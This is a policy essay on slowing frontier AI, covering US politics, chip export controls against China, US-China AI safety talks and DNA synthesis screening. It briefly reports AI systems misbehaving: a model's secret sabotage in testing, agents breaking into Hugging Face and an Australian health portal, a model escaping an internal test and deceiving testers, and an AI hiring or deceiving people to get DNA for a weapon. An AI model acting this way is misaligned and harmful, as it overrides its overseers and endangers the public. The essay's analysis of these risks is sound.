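In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that drastic limits would reduce society's resilience, or its ability to absorb harm and adapt. In their view, restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would make everyone depend on a few models, so a single flaw could affect thousands of products. Fewer people would also be able to study the technology and build defences. As the cost of training falls, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits.

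This is a good argument against licences that only the largest companies can afford. It applies less to a ceiling on the most capable models, which would let smaller developers catch up with the leaders and give defenders more time. Resilience also works best against damage that people can repair. Better computer security may be enough for a wave of hacking, but not for an AI system that nobody can switch off. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that kind of catastrophe speculative, which explains much of their disagreement with MIRI.

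### The backlash in American politics

Opponents of AI laws in the United States have mainly tried to stop the states from regulating. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* (2025) argued that small laboratories could not cope with 50 sets of rules, and listed OpenAI as a supporter of a consistent national approach. The concern about small laboratories is reasonable for AI laws in general, but California's framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

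The White House has continued to oppose state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws that conflict with them. EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws.

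The administration also opposed a Republican bill in Utah that would not have limited AI development. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and let whistleblowers sue. The White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed. Campaigners therefore can't assume that a modest bill will avoid opposition. California's experience suggests that an ambitious bill doesn't necessarily ruin the chances of a later one, since SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047.

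Industry groups and some politicians have proposed that companies accept federal rules in exchange for states giving up some of their powers. For example, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (October 2025) proposed disclosure duties for developers and a three-year bar on certain state laws. A draft by Obernolte and Trahan also included a three-year bar, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Trahan has since proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive.

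Amodei now wants the same. He argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. But according to Diario TI, reports in October described a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that Anthropic lobbies to keep oversight minimal, whatever its chief executive writes. A bill published under Anthropic's name would show which position the company supports.

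AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a committee that can spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. It said it had raised $125 million that year, and chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Meta had reportedly put $65 million into its own committees by February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman was funding opponents of state AI rules little more than a year before he signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence.

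Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's response to Amodei's first essay: "whoever wins AI wins." On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and sets no limit on what the companies may build. It could give false assurance if Congress treats it as a substitute for a law, but it also gives lawmakers a list of safeguards the companies have already accepted.

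The November elections made legislation more likely but did not guarantee it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to get most bills to a vote. Overriding a Trump veto of a limit on AI development would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. States may act sooner, since Democrats will hold 30 governorships. Several large AI companies are based in California but can train models elsewhere, so a state that wants to slow them down would probably have to restrict what they sell there as well as what they build there.

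## Restricting China's access to AI chips

A US law can slow American developers but not Chinese ones, and opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would use the time to catch up. The main American response is to use export controls to keep advanced AI chips out of China. These controls don't hold back the leading companies, so on their own they don't postpone the first dangerous system. But the further behind they keep Chinese developers, the longer American companies could all slow down before a Chinese company overtook them.

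### How the controls work

Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, to sell chips above a performance threshold to any company based in China, and BIS can refuse. The rules also cover chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data. They extend to many foreign products that depend on American technology, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for the American designer Nvidia, may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese firms.

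The first rules, in October 2022, covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. They took into account how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections than its best chip. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains how BIS closed this gap a year later by measuring performance density, which is a chip's computing performance relative to its size. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for China.

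Under President Trump the policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20 |
| July and August 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again, in return for 15% of their value; Beijing restricts imports |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, with the government taking 25% |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 sales case by case instead of presuming refusal |
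| August 2026 | Beijing admits the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops its licensed H200 shipments; BIS restricts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions for selling it to China, including a cap of half the number Nvidia ships to customers in the United States and testing by an independent laboratory.

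Even so, Beijing has been a major obstacle to these sales. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the previous quarter, but then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

### What is missing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls depend on knowing where a chip goes after it is sold and who uses it, but do not themselves provide a way to find out.

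BIS has few people to do this work. In 2024 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Its leadership has also had other priorities. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. A bill that the Senate has passed would help by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines from cases they report.

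Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The institute combined two estimates. For the first, it added up chips that had allegedly gone missing from legal channels, then allowed for undetected cases. For the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips in China and how much each sold. The largest source of uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80%.

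In the biggest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Another case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules. Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power.

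Location checks would make such cases easier to find. Inspectors could visit data centres, owners could sign sworn statements, or chips could report their position when they connect to a network. The US semiconductor industry's association called such requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could of course comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this. On 30 November it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software. Finding a smuggled chip does not switch it off, but Foster plans a further bill requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence to operate.

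Chinese companies can also rent chips that they are not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while Chinese firms rented computing power from data centres there. The November rule requires a supplier to get a licence if a data centre will give companies based in China access to more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators who already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence.

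The rule may not survive a legal challenge, because BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had asked Congress for new authority over it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, a sign that the government was divided.

Chipmaking equipment is the other large gap. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that China bought more than $13 billion worth of deep ultraviolet machines between 2024 and early 2026. These machines print circuits with light, and more than 300 may be running in Chinese factories. They are less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet machines China cannot buy, but engineers can use them to make Huawei's AI chips by exposing each silicon wafer several times. American toolmakers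 are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors, ASML and Tokyo Electron, still are.

### The three bills

Members of both parties want to close these gaps by law, which would also make it harder for a president to relax the controls. Amodei supports all three bills below.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
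| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, and their equivalents for at least 18 months; restrict renting abroad |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, after which Washington could impose them |

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed to be included in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and Trump had to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Before Scott's approval, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was up to a 65% chance of at least a couple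 of the measures passing.

The bills gained support in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied against a similar measure. The Dutch government, which wants to protect ASML, is still trying to stop the MATCH Act. Negotiators have already softened it, so that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

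### How much time the controls buy

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips made in China. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Chinese companies owned an even smaller share of the world's AI computing power, just over 5% at the end of 2025, although including the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would add about three percentage points.

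Chinese developers say the shortage holds them back. McGuire writes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a bigger problem for the company than money. Developers who want looser rules might exaggerate a shortage, but DeepSeek was also using its paper to explain to other researchers why its model fell short.

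In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Chinese developers were already behind before the controls began in October 2022, so the lag doesn't prove that the controls work. Measuring their effect requires comparing the lag with what it would have been without them.

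Suppose again that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and that developers in both countries know the same methods. If American developers have R times as much computing power, Chinese developers reach any given level of effective compute roughly 12 × ln R / ln 15 months later. If the American share of computing power is 72% and the Chinese share is 10%, R is 7.2 and the lag is about nine months, close to the lag Epoch AI measured.

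McGuire says China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese buyers had kept that share of the world's AI computing power, at the expense of the American share, China's lag would be about four or five months, so the controls would account for another four or five. That is a useful addition to a joint American pause, but much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

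The estimate could be wrong in either direction. National shares are a poor guide to the size of the largest training run in each country, and Chinese companies might have bought less than before while American spending rose sharply. On the other hand, the controls may have had little effect at first, because Chinese firms could legally buy H800s until late 2023, and in that case the effect would still be growing. McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own factories could make in a year until at least 2028. The 600,000 chips held up in Hong Kong would have added less, but still about as much computing power as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

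### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had trained on about 2,000 H800s, the chips Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first export controls. Its engineers had reserved part of each chip for handling data traffic and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they waited for data. Commentators at the Brookings Institution argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress because engineers were learning to use limited hardware better.

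The slower connections almost certainly motivated that engineering. But the H800 calculated about as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek bought its chips legally, so V3 shows what a company could do with slightly weakened chips rather than without good ones. A US House committee also concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, having to rely on Huawei hardware later delayed DeepSeek's next model.

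Every developer has a reason to use chips efficiently, since a cheaper training run leaves money for a larger one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 improvements used in V3 and in Meta's Llama 3, and estimated how much computing power their inventors needed. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s. The paper infers that chip controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries. That limits what the controls can achieve, but it does not show that they speed up discovery.

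On the figures above, the controls have cut China's computing power relative to America's to between a third and a half of what it would have been without them. For the controls to have brought Chinese developers closer to the frontier, scarcity would have had to make Chinese methods more than two to three times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and Chinese companies would have had to keep those methods secret. But DeepSeek published V3's methods in detail.

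DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American companies can use them with many more chips. Any discovery DeepSeek made because it was short of chips may therefore bring dangerous systems closer, even while China falls further behind. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect, but it is probably small, because researchers at companies with plenty of chips were looking for the same efficiency gains.

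### Whether the controls built up Huawei

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has grown quickly without much competition from Nvidia. *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Huawei expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would push China to develop competing chipmaking machines sooner, although his company would also lose sales.

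Huawei's output remains small by comparison. Epoch AI expects the following for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and that includes chips made with foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

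The controls have both helped and hurt Huawei. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips buy more from Huawei, which can spend the money on research. But the controls also cut Huawei off from TSMC, foreign memory and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects that until at least 2030, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, will fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

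If the United States had never restricted chips or equipment, Huawei would probably have had fewer customers but much better products. It was designing AI chips before 2022, and China's government had been subsidising chipmakers since 2014. Renewed access to Nvidia's chips doesn't seem to end China's drive for self-sufficiency either. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 and H200, China's government limited imports and encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips. McGuire thinks it was holding out for better chips, but the waiting H200s suggest that it also wants to protect domestic suppliers.

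*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. If China made its own chipmaking machines, memory and chips, later controls would not affect it, and governments monitoring an international pause would have another supply chain to inspect. The controls therefore trade a lead this decade for less influence over chips in the next. That trade makes sense if one expects dangerous AI before 2030, but much less sense if one expects it in 2045.

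This risk is greater if chips are restricted but chipmaking equipment is not, because Huawei then gains both customers and the means to supply them. The Dutch and Japanese exceptions have had some of this effect, and the MATCH Act would reduce it. IO+ cites critics who think a servicing ban would lead Chinese engineers to take apart and copy the machines they already have. But copying would take years, since the machines contain parts from hundreds of specialised suppliers, and China already has strong reasons to try, even without a ban.

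### Whether talk of a race makes a slowdown harder

Supporters of the controls often present them as a way to win a race, which gives companies an excuse not to slow down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises governments for giving up safety rules to stay ahead, and argues that competitors will probably soon match any lead in AI. If so, the United States could give up safeguards for a short-lived advantage. This is a political argument, and nobody has measured whether the controls have changed any company's schedule.

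Talk of a race also began before the controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI. People who want to sell China more chips use similar language. Huang wants AI systems around the world to run on American technology, and Kessler defended H200 sales as strengthening the "American technology ecosystem". So repealing the controls would not end the talk of a race.

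American companies also compete more closely with each other than with Chinese companies. McGuire reports that US cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. A developer that refuses to slow down because of China might refuse just as firmly because of Google. The Chinese threat matters more to a government deciding whether to restrain all American developers, as Trump's answer to Amodei showed.

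The best counterargument is that the controls make a slowdown easier to defend. Amodei wants to pace AI development and seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", so that no authoritarian state can use the delay to take the lead. Mowshowitz, who often criticises him, agrees that America's advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. On the rough estimate above, American companies could all pause for about nine months, instead of four or five, before China caught up.

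If Washington says it wants the largest possible lead, China has reason to suspect that a proposal to pause together is another way of keeping it behind. China has already retaliated against the controls by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, and SemiAnalysis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered renewed Nvidia sales necessary to restart them. But because the controls hurt China, the United States can also offer to relax them in return for a verified agreement.

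Whether the extra months reduce the danger depends on what American developers do with them. Anthropic's six-week delay would use about a sixth of a nine-month lead. None of the three chip bills requires American developers to slow down, so Congress would need to pass a separate law to reserve the rest of that lead for safety work.

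## Warning Chinese researchers and officials

The 2022 LessWrong commenter wanted to translate key texts on AI risk into Mandarin to persuade Chinese developers of the danger, whereas export controls try to hold them back. Chinese researchers and officials who took the danger seriously might slow down on their own or agree with the Americans to slow down together. But readers would also learn from these texts how powerful AI could become, which might make them race harder.

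### What exists in Chinese

Three of the best-known books on AI risk came out in Chinese before 2022: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2018 and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2020. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* followed in 2023. That year a group led from Peking University published a long survey of alignment research in English and Chinese. AI researchers in China generally read English papers, so translations are more useful to officials, journalists and students. AI models can now produce a decent translation in minutes, so another volunteer translator would add little.

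Choosing the right words is harder, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who reads about AI *anquan* may think of hackers or banned content rather than a system that resists its operators. In 2018 Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours advised against rushing to translate the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, into Chinese. He thought early mistakes would be hard to undo. Early mistakes in explaining AI risk would also be hard to undo, especially if officials first hear it described in a way that sounds like a foreign campaign against Chinese technology.

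Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, advises Chinese developers on safety. It also publishes reports in English on what Chinese laboratories and regulators are doing, which corrects foreigners who assume that nobody in China cares about safety. In July 2025, Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models, including red lines that developers should not cross. A Chinese company can adopt a framework like this without appearing to follow American advice.

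### Scientists and companies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. They met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, as well as Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In Beijing they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its developers.

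China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous weaknesses. They did not promise to hold back a model that failed. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax did promise this by joining the Seoul agreement, but none of the twelve safety policies on METR's list comes from a Chinese company. Helping one of these three companies write and publish a policy would be a useful next step for an organisation like Concordia.

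Foreign researchers could also send Chinese developers their test results. For example, Lynch and colleagues could describe Kimi K2.6's one secret act of sabotage to Moonshot, the Beijing company that made the model. Moonshot's engineers would learn more from that than from another general book about AI risk.

### What the contacts have changed

Some official Chinese documents resemble the scientists' agreement. In September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting, a government standards committee published an AI safety governance framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. An update published on 14 September 2026 says AI is tending towards recursive self-improvement and warns that it may develop faster than humans can anticipate or control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

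The dates are compatible with influence from the dialogues, but they don't prove it. OpenAI had discussed power-seeking and self-copying in its technical report on GPT-4 a year before the Beijing meeting, and Chinese officials could have read it. Some Chinese participants were also already worried before the dialogues began. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who helped convene the dialogues, had signed the extinction statement five months before the first meeting.

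Some of the official language predates the dialogues. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese government committee had used almost the same words in ethical norms for AI in September 2021, two years before the first dialogue. The committee's chair, Xue Lan, later took part in the dialogues and could pass ideas from them to officials, but he had this idea before they began. Better evidence of the dialogues' influence would be an early draft of the 2024 framework without the passage on self-copying, or an account by someone who helped write the framework.

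Neither version of the framework forces a developer to stop. The contacts have probably made it easier for Chinese scientists to raise the danger with their government, but there is little evidence that they have slowed the development of a Chinese model.

### The government channel

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration restarted the talks in September 2026. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leaders of the first round of the renewed talks.

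After a summit in Washington on 24 and 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government uses "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident.

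The channel is meant to limit damage rather than delay AI. If AI agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company's computers, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, but only if the American government knew about the accident and China believed the American explanation.

Both governments therefore need to hear from their own companies first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, makes this point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He adds that the two sides must agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably need dedicated technical staff. No US federal law requires AI companies to report such incidents, although California does and New York soon will. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within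 hours, but those rules would not necessarily cover a model's escape from an internal test.

Chinese commentators have listed similar gaps. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the negotiators had run short of time in September and left specific problems for November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that they define serious risks, set reporting deadlines and decide what happens when one side fails to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the negotiators next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This is especially urgent for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

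The November meetings settled little of this in public. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

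Negotiators scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. In early December the channel still had no published definition of an incident, reporting deadline or named staff. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

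Other governments may be able to agree on more. UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that China and Australia decided in November to set up their own dialogue on AI safety. An OpenAI agent had earlier breached an Australian government health portal, so Australia has a reason to want a warning system. It also has no frontier developer to protect.

### Did AlphaGo start a race?

The main historical example behind the fear of informing a rival is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months after Ke's defeat, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into a space race. The New York Times had reported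 in 2017 that two professors who had worked with the government on its AI plans described AlphaGo similarly.

The professors' account is the best evidence for the claim because they saw some of the planning. Kai-Fu Lee's account is weaker evidence because he ran a fund that invested in Chinese AI companies and benefited from a story about national awakening.

The Ke Jie match almost certainly came too late to prompt the plan. The government had already added AI to its list of major national science projects in February 2017, three months before the match. Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible trigger, but AI was already one of the priorities in the government's "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015. In May 2016, about two months after Lee's match in Seoul, four government bodies issued a three-year plan for AI, which they had probably begun to prepare before the match.

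Officials also had other reasons to act. The White House published a research strategy for AI in October 2016, and the Chinese plan says major developed countries are treating AI as a national strategy. AlphaGo probably made the plan more urgent and ambitious, but China would very likely have adopted some national AI plan without it.

AlphaGo is also a poor test of how people respond to warnings. DeepMind showed that its program could win, and said nothing during the matches about AI causing a catastrophe. The example supports the fear that displays of power attract competitors, but it doesn't show how officials would respond to evidence that a more powerful system might escape their control.

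### How China answered Amodei

Amodei's first essay on slowing down, published on 12 September 2026, is a more relevant case, though he addressed it mainly to Americans. He described the danger of recursive self-improvement, but he also asked Washington to stop sales to China of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and rented computing power (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

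Chinese state media focused on those demands. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* quotes the Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of coordinating to preserve American dominance, and compared their proposed cooperation to a club that writes its rules before announcing its guest list. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering.

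Even so, these responses did not dismiss the danger. The updated safety framework, which warned about recursive self-improvement, came out on the same day as the two editorials. China Daily also argued that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper as supporting the planned talks on AI safety. The Global Times argued against excluding China, claiming that exclusion would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

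The hostile editorials did not stop the September agreement. Officials had planned the talks before the essay appeared, so Amodei can't take credit for them either. It is hard to tell how China would respond to an American slowdown that came without new chip restrictions. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who accuse both supporters and opponents of a slowdown of trying to contain China, so some critics would probably remain suspicious whatever Americans proposed. An actual American pause, which Lifland recommends, would be harder to dismiss than an essay, because American companies would have to give something up.

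### What a warning can still give away

A rival that is warned about AI learns both how much it could win and how much everyone could lose. Grace's two-player game can separate these effects. Let V be the amount a lone builder takes from the other side if the world survives, and p the chance of destruction. With her other payoffs unchanged, a player who builds while the other holds back gains (1 − p)V − 10p − 1 on average. Building alone has a positive expected payoff when p is below (V − 1)/(V + 10). Doubling V from Grace's 10 to 20 raises the threshold from 45% to 63%.

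| What the rival believes | V | p | Average gain from building alone | Best response to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is useful and dangerous | 10 | 50% | −1 | Hold back |
| AI is twice as valuable, no more dangerous | 20 | 50% | +4 | Build |
| AI is twice as valuable and more dangerous | 20 | 70% | −2 | Hold back |

These numbers are invented, but they show when a warning backfires. A rival that starts in the first row and hears only about AI's power moves to the second and begins to build. A rival already in the second row knows how valuable AI is, so only the news about danger can change its decision. That news has to be convincing, because raising the rival's estimate of p from 50% to 60% would not change the decision.

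In 2015 a government might have learned something new about the value of AI from a warning about its risks. By 2026 China had been carrying out a national AI plan for nine years, so its government would learn almost nothing new about AI's value from a translated book about extinction.

A warning can still reveal how close American companies are to a breakthrough and what methods they use. If Chinese officials believe that these companies are months from AI that builds better AI, they may conclude that the first country to succeed will stay ahead permanently, and speed up their own work. But the companies announce such progress themselves, to customers and investors, so an outside campaigner reveals little by repeating it. People who talk to Chinese developers can explain how a model deceived its testers, which safeguards failed and what to check before releasing the next model, without describing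 how a laboratory automates its research.

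## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can limit the harm from AI by checking who is buying and what they are asking for. The 2022 LessWrong commenter had this in mind when naming IDT, one of the largest of these suppliers. Screening does not slow AI development, but it is meant to keep people from deliberately creating an epidemic as AI systems get better at biology.

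### Why a weapon-maker might need a supplier

An AI model can help design a virus, but somebody still has to turn the design into physical DNA and then into a working virus. Laboratories closely guard their samples of the worst pathogens, and only two are allowed to keep smallpox. But the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, and a supplier can turn a sequence into DNA and ship it to the customer.

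Scientists have rebuilt viruses from synthetic DNA for legitimate research. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history with the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), adds the influenza strain behind the 1918 pandemic and horsepox, a close relative of smallpox. An AI system trying to make a biological weapon would depend on suppliers even more than a person would, because it can't do physical work itself. It would have to order online and then hire or deceive someone to do the laboratory work.

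Experts disagree about how much of the danger depends on DNA bought from suppliers. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report of a news story in *Science*.

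Getting the DNA is also only one step. The research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed a 2025 study in which novices did laboratory work with help from language models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may give better advice, which would make the remaining physical obstacles more important.

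### How a supplier checks an order

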